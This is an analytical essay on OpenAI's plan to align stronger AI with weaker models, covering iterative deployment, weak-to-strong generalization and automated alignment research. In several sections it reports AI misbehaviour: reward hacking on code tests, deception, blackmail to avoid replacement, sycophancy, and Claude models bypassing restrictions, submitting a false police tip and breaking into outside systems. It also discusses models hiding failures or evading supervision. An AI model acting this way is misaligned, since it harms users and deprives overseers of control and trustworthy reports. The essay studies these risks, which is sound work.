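# OpenAI's bet on learning from weaker AI systems: iterative deployment and automated alignment research

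## What OpenAI proposed in 2022 and 2023

In 2022 and 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out a plan for making very powerful AI systems safe with the help of less powerful ones. The company would release each generation of models to the public and learn from the failures, use existing models to help train stronger ones, and eventually hand most of its safety research over to AI. The case for this plan is in six documents. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team at the time, wrote or co-wrote five of them. He has since continued the work at Anthropic, a rival company.

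Alignment means making an AI system do what its developers and users intend, including when they cannot check its work. The plan concerns systems far more capable than those of 2022. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human.

When a model lacks the ability to do a task, the failure is usually obvious because its code does not run or its proof has a gap. A failure of alignment may look like success, as when a model writes code that passes its tests but contains a flaw nobody asked for, or gives a false answer that pleases the person grading it.

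In the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and pick the ones they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer, and then train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The method therefore rewards answers people approve of, even when they approve by mistake. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argued that AGI trained the way today's best models are could learn to act deceptively, because deception can earn a higher reward.

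Most engineering improves because engineers see their mistakes and can correct them. People disagree about whether alignment research will improve in the same way. Critics of OpenAI's approach point out that a system with false beliefs about chemistry will make bad predictions, which its developers will notice, while a system with the wrong goals can predict chemistry as well as one with the right goals. Leike answered that researchers can make such failures visible, for instance by deliberately training a deceptive model and testing whether their methods detect it.

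### The six documents

Leike first proposed the central idea on his own blog in 2022. Humans might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment without help, so he suggested aiming for what software companies call a "minimal viable product", the simplest version worth having. Here that meant an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its successors.

In August 2022 Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu made this the company's programme, in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). It had three pillars:

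1. training AI systems with human feedback;
2. training AI systems to help humans evaluate other AI systems;
3. training AI systems to do alignment research.

The second and third pillars each make up for a weakness in the one before. RLHF works only while people can judge the output, and when they can't, models might learn "to tell our human evaluators what they want to hear". AI assistance helps people judge more, but Leike, Schulman and Wu knew of no method that would keep working at every level of capability, so they wanted AI systems to look for better ones. They thought they could probably build a useful research system without fundamentally new ideas.

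Leike then defended the programme under his own name, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), published in December. He gave five reasons:

1. AI had developed in a favourable direction. Leike had once expected the path to AGI to run through agents that learn from scratch by playing games and know little about people. Large language models arrive with a great deal of knowledge about human values, and RLHF had worked on them better than he expected.
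2. The goal is modest. A research system needs no internet access, no persistent memory and no long-term goals, and it can be worse than humans at most things.
3. Evaluating work is easier than producing it.
4. Researchers can iterate, once they have a system that works at all and a measure that tells them whether a change improved it.
5. Language models will become smart enough for the job, since much alignment work consists of reading and writing text.

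Leike qualified this optimism by putting the burden of proof on whoever claims that a new system is sufficiently aligned, however well its predecessors behaved. He also left open whether evaluating code is easier than writing it if you are not allowed to run it. This question bears on the problem of failures that look like success, because someone who suspects a hidden trap in the code cannot safely run it to check. Leike conceded that rewriting the code from scratch might then be easier than finding the flaw.

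In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Altman tied the research programme to OpenAI's practice of releasing models. He argued that gradual release gives society time to adapt and keeps OpenAI out of situations where it has "one shot to get it right". He also wrote that AI would first help people evaluate and monitor complex models, and later help find new alignment techniques.

In July 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, raised the target from AGI to superintelligence. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team with a four-year deadline and its own share of computing power. Leike and Sutskever wrote that RLHF and similar techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", since people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human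 level, train, validate and stress-test it, and then run it at great scale. A solution would have to come with evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety communities.

The last of the six was a research paper from December 2023. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used an experiment to study how humans could supervise something smarter than themselves. A small model stood in for the human and trained a larger one. The larger model usually did better than its supervisor, though not as well as it could have with correct labels.

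### Test case, supervisor, researcher

Across these documents weaker AI systems have three different jobs.

In iterative deployment, developers release a weaker model to the public as a test case and apply what they learn from its failures to the next model.

A weaker model acting as a supervisor supplies or improves the training signal for a stronger one. It may help people judge work by the stronger model that they could not judge alone, as in the family of methods called scalable oversight. Or it may label the training data by itself, as in the experiments of Burns and colleagues.

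An AI system used as a researcher does the alignment work. "Weaker" here means weaker than the superintelligence it is meant to help align, since the system has to be about as good as a human expert. In July 2023, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told Daniel Filan that he pictured AI taking over one type of task after another, rather than replacing one employee after another, until it did 99% or 99.9% of the tasks and people concentrated on the rest.

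One can accept any of these ideas and reject the other two. Someone could think public release is the best way to discover how models go wrong but doubt that a small model can train a larger one or that anyone could check an AI's research. A company could use small models to train large ones without releasing any of them, and leave the research to humans. Leike's example of a safe research system is a theorem prover, which takes a formal mathematical statement and returns a proof or a counterexample. It involves neither public release nor a weaker supervisor, and an ordinary proof-checking program can confirm that the proof is right.

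OpenAI's plan closely connects the three roles. The automated researcher needs a trustworthy training signal, which has to come from AI-assisted supervision, and confidence that any of it works comes largely from experience with earlier models. An objection to one role can therefore damage the whole plan, even if it doesn't refute the other two.

### The argument as a whole

Put in order, the reasoning of the six documents needs five premises:

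1. Lessons carry over from one generation of models to the next.
2. Failures show up while people can still recover from them.
3. Weak supervision can train stronger models.
4. AI can do alignment research that people can check.
5. Developers act on what they learn in time.

If all five hold, each generation of models helps make the next one safe, and the process can continue up to systems that no human could have aligned directly.

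The first two premises are distinct. Even if every lesson from today's models applies fully to tomorrow's, a new kind of failure could first appear in a model that can hide it or do irreversible harm with it. Leike and Sutskever allowed for something like this in a footnote to the July 2023 announcement. One of the assumptions they said might break was their models' inability "to successfully detect and undermine supervision during training".

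The fifth premise is about companies, so no experiment on a model can establish it. Altman promised that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the risks of release outweighed the benefits, and wrote that safety progress has to grow relative to progress in capabilities. A company may fail to do either under commercial pressure, even if its alignment methods work.

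### The limitations OpenAI listed

Leike, Schulman and Wu ended the August 2022 document with five limitations of their own approach, and later critics have often developed one or another of them:

- The plan gives too little weight to robustness (whether a model behaves well on unusual or hostile inputs) and to interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). OpenAI was underinvesting in both.
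- AI assistance in evaluation could amplify even subtle inconsistencies, biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant.
- Aligning AGI probably involves very different problems from aligning the models of 2022. The three expected a fairly continuous transition, but after a sharp break most of the lessons from current models might be of no direct use.
- The hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with the training signal, although a good signal would be necessary anyway.
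- The least capable system that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless somebody has aligned it properly.

The 2023 Superalignment plan partly addressed the complaint about robustness and interpretability by including automated searches for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings in the validation stage. A much more serious objection is that a model good enough to be a useful researcher may already be dangerous. If so, people must solve most of the problem before the minimal viable product can help them. Leike told Filan that he regarded this as an empirical question, because developers can measure how good a model is at lying coherently or copying itself out of the company's servers, and compare that with how much it helps with research. This approach is reasonable, but it depends on the model not hiding what it can do.

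### What became of the Superalignment team

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years. "Compute" means computing power, in practice access to the specialised chips that train and run models. The pledge covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of what it acquired later. The four years would have ended in mid-2027, as Leike confirmed to Filan.

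The team lasted ten months. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, with Sutskever voting in favor. The staff rebelled and Altman returned, but Sutskever never went back to work. In May 2024 Sutskever formally left, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote publicly that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (2024). OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

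*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives the fullest account of the compute pledge. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised amount, and that the leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One of them said that nobody had ever explained how to count the 20%, which could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% at first with the bulk in the final year. Five of the sources said that access got worse after the November crisis, while one said that the shortage had been there from the start.

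These people spoke anonymously, but Leike had said under his own name that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Strictly, OpenAI could not have broken the pledge after ten months, because it covered four years and set no schedule. But it is hard to see how OpenAI meant to solve the problem by mid-2027 while refusing chips to a team that was far below its allowance.

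OpenAI later described the pledge differently. In a letter that Senator Brian Schatz's office published, a group of senators asked in the summer of 2024 what the company was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. According to NDTV, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that it would uphold the promise "over multiple years", and Altman wrote on 1 August that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company". In the original announcement, OpenAI had assigned the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It also said it expected many teams to contribute, which gives some support to a reading wider than one team. But it described work on the safety of current products as additional to the new effort, and Altman's version is broad enough to count that work towards the 20%.

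After Leike resigned, the programme split between OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the resignation by calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn read this as a shift away from theoretical work on future models and towards testing models under development, which is close to the test-case role. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May "to continue the superalignment mission", with a new team for scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, which are the supervisor and researcher roles.

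Others followed him out of OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that Schulman and Wu had left by late August, so all three people who wrote the August 2022 programme were gone. Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, had also left by then. OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since. In July 2026 it again placed its safety teams under a research lead, while its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026).

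## Do lessons from deployed models carry over to stronger ones?

Developers can learn about their next model from a released one only if the two are alike in the ways that matter for safety. OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment depends on that similarity, and on the failures worth learning from showing up while they still do little harm.

### Altman's case for gradual release

In a 2023 essay published by OpenAI, Altman began with the social case for gradual deployment. He expected powerful AI to speed up progress in general, and thought people would cope better with many small adjustments than with one large one. Gradual deployment would let users discover the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, give governments time to write rules, and let people work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

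He also argued that most expert predictions about AI had turned out wrong, so a company that planned without experience would probably prepare for the wrong problems. It would do better to release a model, see what happened and correct course. Releasing weaker models first was also supposed to reduce "one shot" situations, because the developer would make some of its mistakes on systems that could do little damage.

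The pace of change Altman expected is a problem for his essay's argument. He thought AI that could speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly fast, and that even a slow transition would go "pretty quickly in the final stages". If the last few generations arrive close together, developers will have the least time to learn when the lessons matter most. His answer was that developers would probably need to coordinate and slow down at critical points.

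OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, made the assumption of continuity explicit. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a jump, in which case developers could practice for it only by treating weak models as if they were dangerous. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, each the best guide to the next. It cautioned that lessons from earlier models, or from different training methods, are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

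OpenAI gave GPT-2 as its example of the old attitude. It had announced the language model in February 2019 and at first withheld it for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had taken part in that decision and rejected the company's account. Nolan (2025) reported his objections in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each stage, which is what the company now calls iterative deployment. He also said that nobody had based the decision on expecting a sudden jump.

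Brundage worried more about what the new account implied for future releases. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that required people who raise concerns to have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without it the company would "just keep shipping". In an earlier version of the GPT-2 passage in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI called the caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems, which supports his reading. The page now uses the milder word "outsized".

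Brundage seems right that continuity doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. Leike had put that burden on whoever claims that a new system is aligned, even though he expected a fairly continuous path. The size of each step matters too. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little.

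### What two releases taught OpenAI

OpenAI made InstructGPT by further training its language model GPT-3, with human feedback, to follow instructions. In August 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred InstructGPT to a model 100 times larger that lacked this training. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wrote that he would have been amazed by an improvement equivalent to even a fivefold increase in size.

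Some customers then found InstructGPT much less creative than the models without the extra training, a loss that OpenAI had not noticed and public benchmarks had not revealed. They came across this side effect, which nobody had thought to measure, because they were using the model for a wide range of tasks that they cared about enough to pay for.

This is the mechanism Altman had in mind, and it worked, but under easy conditions. Leike, Schulman and Wu pointed out that people could judge most of these tasks without much trouble and that the models were not smarter than the people judging them.

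The second example, which reflects less well on OpenAI, is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

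The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

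OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. No test measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impression against the favourable results. It went with the results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Releasing the model exposed a fault that the formal tests had missed, and OpenAI reversed the release within days. But the trial was itself a small release, and its results were misleading. People often like a model that agrees with them, and this had also distorted the training. More feedback of that kind would not have helped, but it did help when somebody asked whether the model's behaviour was good for users as well as popular with them.

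OpenAI also knew about the fault before the update. Leike, Schulman and Wu had warned of it in 2022, and staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But the company had no test for it and no rule that would let such a test stop a launch. It said afterward that it would introduce both. The episode did show OpenAI how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which would have been hard to discover in a laboratory.

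### Failures that only a stronger system can produce

Anyone could notice InstructGPT's dullness or GPT-4o's flattery after using the model for a while. The most serious objection to iterative deployment is that a model can hide other failures.

Altman sent a draft of the 2023 essay to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long argued that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. Soares answered that deploying weak systems would not help with the "one shot" problems he expected or smooth out the sharp changes he foresaw. Altman had written in the draft of avoiding a "one shot" scenario, and changed this to minimising such scenarios in the published essay. Soares thought edits like this made room for his view, but that Altman had not come any closer to holding it.

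He also pointed out that developers can learn from a model without releasing it, for instance by studying its internal workings. He thought that if capabilities stopped advancing, researchers would have many years of such work to catch up on.

The objection concerns a model that has goals its developers would not want and would act on them if it could get away with it. While the model is weak, it misses its chances or takes them so clumsily that the developers catch it and train the behaviour away. Once it is strong enough to tell when people can still correct it, it behaves well until they can't. All the failures on record would then come from models too weak to hide them, so developers could fix every one and still know little about the case that worries them most.

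Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made a more detailed version of this argument in late 2025. He is no pessimist about today's models, which he considers pretty well aligned. His point is that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the hard problems:

- People can still read what a model did and tell whether it was wrong, so they have correct answers to train and test against. They will lose these once models do work that people cannot follow.
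- The bad behaviour found so far is easy to recognise. Models have written their bad intentions into their visible reasoning, and researchers can bring the behaviour out with invented scenarios.
- Companies had done little training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit. A model that gathers resources and influence, and avoids being shut down, will do better at such tasks, so training on them could reward exactly the tendencies people fear.

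The last point directly challenges continuity, because capabilities could rise smoothly while companies switch to a kind of training that produces new failures. OpenAI's caveat about "different training methods" allows for this. Hubinger puts the chance of disaster from each of these problems below 50%.

In 2022, Leike compared aligning current models to playing a game "on easy mode". He reasoned that struggling even with these models would have been very bad news, so researchers' success must be somewhat encouraging. He added that they might still fail with stronger models.

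Suppose someone gives a one-third chance to each of three possibilities: alignment is easy throughout, easy now and hard later, or hard from the start. After seeing current models turn out well, that person can rule out the last and should give each of the other two a chance of one half. The early success doesn't favor either of them, because it was equally likely under both. Leike and his critics disagree mostly about which of these two is true, and settling that requires other evidence, such as whether failures are getting harder to detect.

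Other researchers are more confident that the lessons carry over. They argue that AI developers should be able to learn from failures, as engineers do when a bridge falls, as long as no single failure is irreversible. They argue that no failure will be irreversible because training a new model is slow and expensive, progress has been smooth, and no new model will be far enough ahead of the rest to seize control.

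Hubinger agreed that a sudden takeover by one model is unlikely. He worries that a misaligned model will help to design its successor and pass its goals on, so that the decisive failure goes unnoticed. He also argued that the steps between models can grow even when progress is smooth, citing measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human. This length has been doubling at a roughly constant rate, so each generation gains more hours than the one before.

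Critics replied that the gains are constant when counted in doublings, and that indexes built from benchmark scores have risen in roughly a straight line. These figures don't resolve the disagreement, because none of them measures how much of a new model's work people and older models can still check.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Since 2022, companies have begun to train language models much more heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. This large change in training partly tests the premise. Leike described the results in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026.

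The models behaved badly at first. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on tests meant to check its code. OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in evaluations, and its successor o3 lied a lot. Most of these early models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. In early 2025, Leike was nervous enough about this behavior to write an internal memo, which he now says "didn't age well".

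He changed his mind because of automated auditing, which he regards as the best available measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one. An AI auditor receives a scenario, such as an assistant for an illegal online market, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A separate model then judges the result. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (May 2025) did worse than Sonnet 4.5 (September), which did worse than Opus 4.5 (November). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. After Anthropic added some training data aimed at blackmail and similar behaviour, such behaviour fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

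The best evidence that lessons carry over is that developers found fairly simple remedies for new failures that appeared after a change in training, and those remedies kept working in the following models as reinforcement learning continued to grow. But the companies learned much of this from their own tests, so the evidence supports using weaker models as test cases more than it supports releasing them.

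The scores also need some discounting. Anthropic used the audits to guide its fixes, so part of the improvement may come from getting better at passing the audits. A model may also behave well only because it notices it is being tested. Anthropic removed a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and the finished model was both less aware and less misaligned. If awareness had been the main cause of the good behaviour, reducing it would probably have made the model more misaligned. Leike concluded that the effect was minor, but said he could not speak for other companies' models. He also wrote that alignment research was still relatively easy because people could read and understand what the models produced.

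Anthropic's later incident reports are less reassuring. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassing restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task as given works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

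Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case from 18 July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from filling in forms.

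The tip went to spam and no investigator acted on it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its own test logs only on 28 September, more than two months later. The police learned of it from Anthropic in October and called the delay "unacceptable".

A more serious failure took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. This makes their behaviour hard to judge, and the search for these cases is more revealing. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It did not find a fourth, from January 2026, until August.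 It then searched 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

The evidence was already in Anthropic's records, but the company missed it because there was too much to read. Failures can therefore go unnoticed for months even if no model is capable of hiding them. The harm from the tip was small, and Anthropic responded as a developer should to a recoverable failure. It changed its training and cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. But a much more capable model might do a great deal in two months, so the same delay could be too long.

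Studies by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute in 2026 also found that models' visible reasoning was becoming less informative to their overseers. Hubinger had cited readable reasoning as one of the main reasons failures were still easy to catch. This trend suggests that alignment does get harder later, a question that early success does not help to answer.

### Do developers act on what they learn?

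OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days. The fault was public, and OpenAI could fix it by restoring the previous week's model. Acting on a lesson is much harder when it means delaying a new model while competitors carry on.

Critics of iterative deployment argue that it adds to this pressure. Each release gives competitors something to match, and a company that considers itself careful can always justify hurrying by pointing to a less careful rival. Gradual release could therefore shorten the time it was supposed to give society. With several developers in the race, a mistake by any one of them could be disastrous. Soares suspected that the argument for gradual release was partly a rationalisation for continuing the enjoyable work of making models more capable.

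Altman's 2023 promise to change course listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could outweigh the benefits of deployment, along with helping malicious actors and disrupting society. Soares had found the promise too vague in the draft and asked Altman to spell it out. Altman published it without a threshold for changing course, and added wording that limited the promise to plans "around continuous deployment". Read literally, OpenAI could keep the promise by releasing less while building stronger models as fast as before.

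OpenAI's 2025 statement suggests that a change might involve limiting a risky model to trusted users, running it only in a constrained setting, or releasing tools the model had developed while keeping the model itself private. Any of these would reduce the danger from a release, but would also give OpenAI less of the feedback from ordinary use that iterative deployment depends on.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that in September 2026 Altman backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a slowdown. This is consistent with what Altman wrote in 2023 about coordinating at critical points, and it is some evidence that he takes the danger of a race seriously. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI will keep its promise to change its plans, because a joint slowdown depends on what competitors do, and Altman did not make the 2023 promise conditional on competitors changing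 their plans too.

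## Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

OpenAI could fix the flattery in GPT-4o because people recognised it once they saw it. Its plan also has to work for models whose output people cannot judge, such as a million lines of complicated code that may be unsafe to run. Those models still need a training signal, and that signal will contain mistakes.

Burns and colleagues studied this problem by analogy, using a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman model. The large model might learn to copy the small one's mistakes, since the training rewards it for matching the small model's labels. But it may already have picked up the relevant abilities in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. A model that can write complicated code, for example, can probably also judge to some extent whether the code does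 what the user asked. If the large model already has the abilities it needs, the supervisor only has to indicate which ones to use, and flawed labels may be good enough for that.

### The experiment

For each task, the experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. These are the weak labels.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the weak labels.
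3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones. A PGR of 1 doesn't make a model reliable, since the student in this example would still get a fifth of the questions wrong.

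All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself.

### Results on three kinds of task

For the first set of tasks, Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. With simple training on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. Larger students recovered more of it than smaller ones, which is encouraging because the models people will need to supervise will keep growing.

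On chess puzzles, by contrast, PGR for a given supervisor fell as the student grew. It could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Some large students did worse after training by a much weaker supervisor than they did with no puzzle training.

Using models of intermediate size helped, with each model labelling data for a somewhat larger one. OpenAI's wider plan is structured the same way, with each generation helping to align the next. But the intermediate models brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on the third task, reward modelling.

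In the reward modeling task, the student had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Simple training recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. This matters more than the chess result because RLHF depends on a reward model to represent human judgment. The share recovered rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student first practised predicting the text of the conversations, without seeing which answers people had preferred. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They measured only accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable these reward models would be once another model was trained to score highly on them.

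### The confidence loss

The most striking improvement came from a change to the training on language tasks. A "loss" is the number that training tries to reduce, normally a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the labels. The confidence loss adds a second term, which rewards the student for sticking to its own answer:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is yes, f_w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is f rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. The student therefore learns the task from its supervisor first and is penalized less for disagreeing with it later.

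The formula amounts to training the student on a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's own rounded answer. If the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.2 and the student's rounded answer is yes, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. Training then pushes the student towards yes, even though the supervisor's label favours no.

For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The 25% baseline applies only to this widest gap and differs from the "about half" baseline that Burns and colleagues give for GPT-2-level supervision of GPT-4. When the two models were close in size, the confidence loss had little effect or slightly reduced performance. It also used the fact that half the correct answers in each dataset were yes, which has no obvious equivalent when a model writes essays or code.

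The method seems to work by reducing overfitting to the supervisor. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, within a single pass through the data, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have added about 15 points to PGR, but finding that point requires correct labels. Larger students copied their supervisor's errors less than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so.

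### How good is the analogy?

Burns and colleagues named two main ways in which their experiment might be easier than the real problem. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of a small language model.

They tested an extreme version of this by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct" or "incorrect". This made copying trivial, and the effect almost vanished. Average PGR was 0.002 with simple training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The test overstates the danger, because the questions won't include human supervisors' errors in practice. But it shows that the effect depends on the supervisor being hard for the student to copy.

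Human raters also make systematic mistakes, such as favouring answers that agree with them, and a student can learn those much more easily than random ones. In a separate test where the labels had random errors at the same rate, the student largely ignored the errors and did much better than its labels.

The second difference is that the pretraining text contained many human-level answers to questions like those in the tests. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may never have appeared in any text, which could make it harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues checked this with image models pretrained on pictures without category labels. The supervisor, an old image classifier called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time, the better student 64.2% and its ceiling 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. The effect therefore doesn't depend entirely on having seen the answers, but this test didn't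 involve superhuman knowledge, since people can recognise objects in photographs.

People may also be able to label easy problems reliably but not hard ones. When Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles with correct labels, the models did no better on the hardest puzzles than they had without the training.

Another problem is that the experiments relied on correct answers. Calculating PGR requires them, and Burns and colleagues checked their results against them many times while choosing methods. They reduced the risk of overfitting by holding back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets. But the best method differed from task to task, and people supervising a superhuman model would have to choose one without correct answers to check against.

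### Replication and later work

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. Four of the 25 datasets were uninformative because every model got nearly everything right. On the other 21, the student always beat its supervisor.

EleutherAI tried retraining the student on its own improved labels, discarding suspicious labels and changing the loss, but none of these additions helped consistently. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the original result, since Burns and colleagues had also found little benefit for models of roughly this size. EleutherAI concluded that developers would need a "validation set", a source of correct answers more reliable than ordinary human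 supervision, to confirm that a model had generalized as they wanted.

Researchers working by hand have made slow progress on small open models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap, and that AI agents later beat this result.

Theorists have studied when the effect should occur. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises two earlier results: a student can surpass its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes, and the more the two disagree, the larger the gain. The rules the student could learn can be pictured as a region that contains the correct rule but not the supervisor's. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor's rule. If the region has no dents or holes, that point is always closer to the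 correct rule than the supervisor's rule is. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes the condition on the region's shape and finds that larger students and more confident predictions favour the effect, which fits the success of the confidence loss.

The picture fails if the student never learned the right concept, because the correct rule then lies outside the region. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with hundreds of copies of two models, saved at different points in pretraining. Supervisors of about one billion parameters trained each copy to predict which answers people found helpful or harmless. The earliest copies failed to beat their supervisors. Later copies did beat them, but their accuracy levelled off short of perfect. Success correlated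 with how easily a simple classifier could read the correct answer from the model's internal activity.

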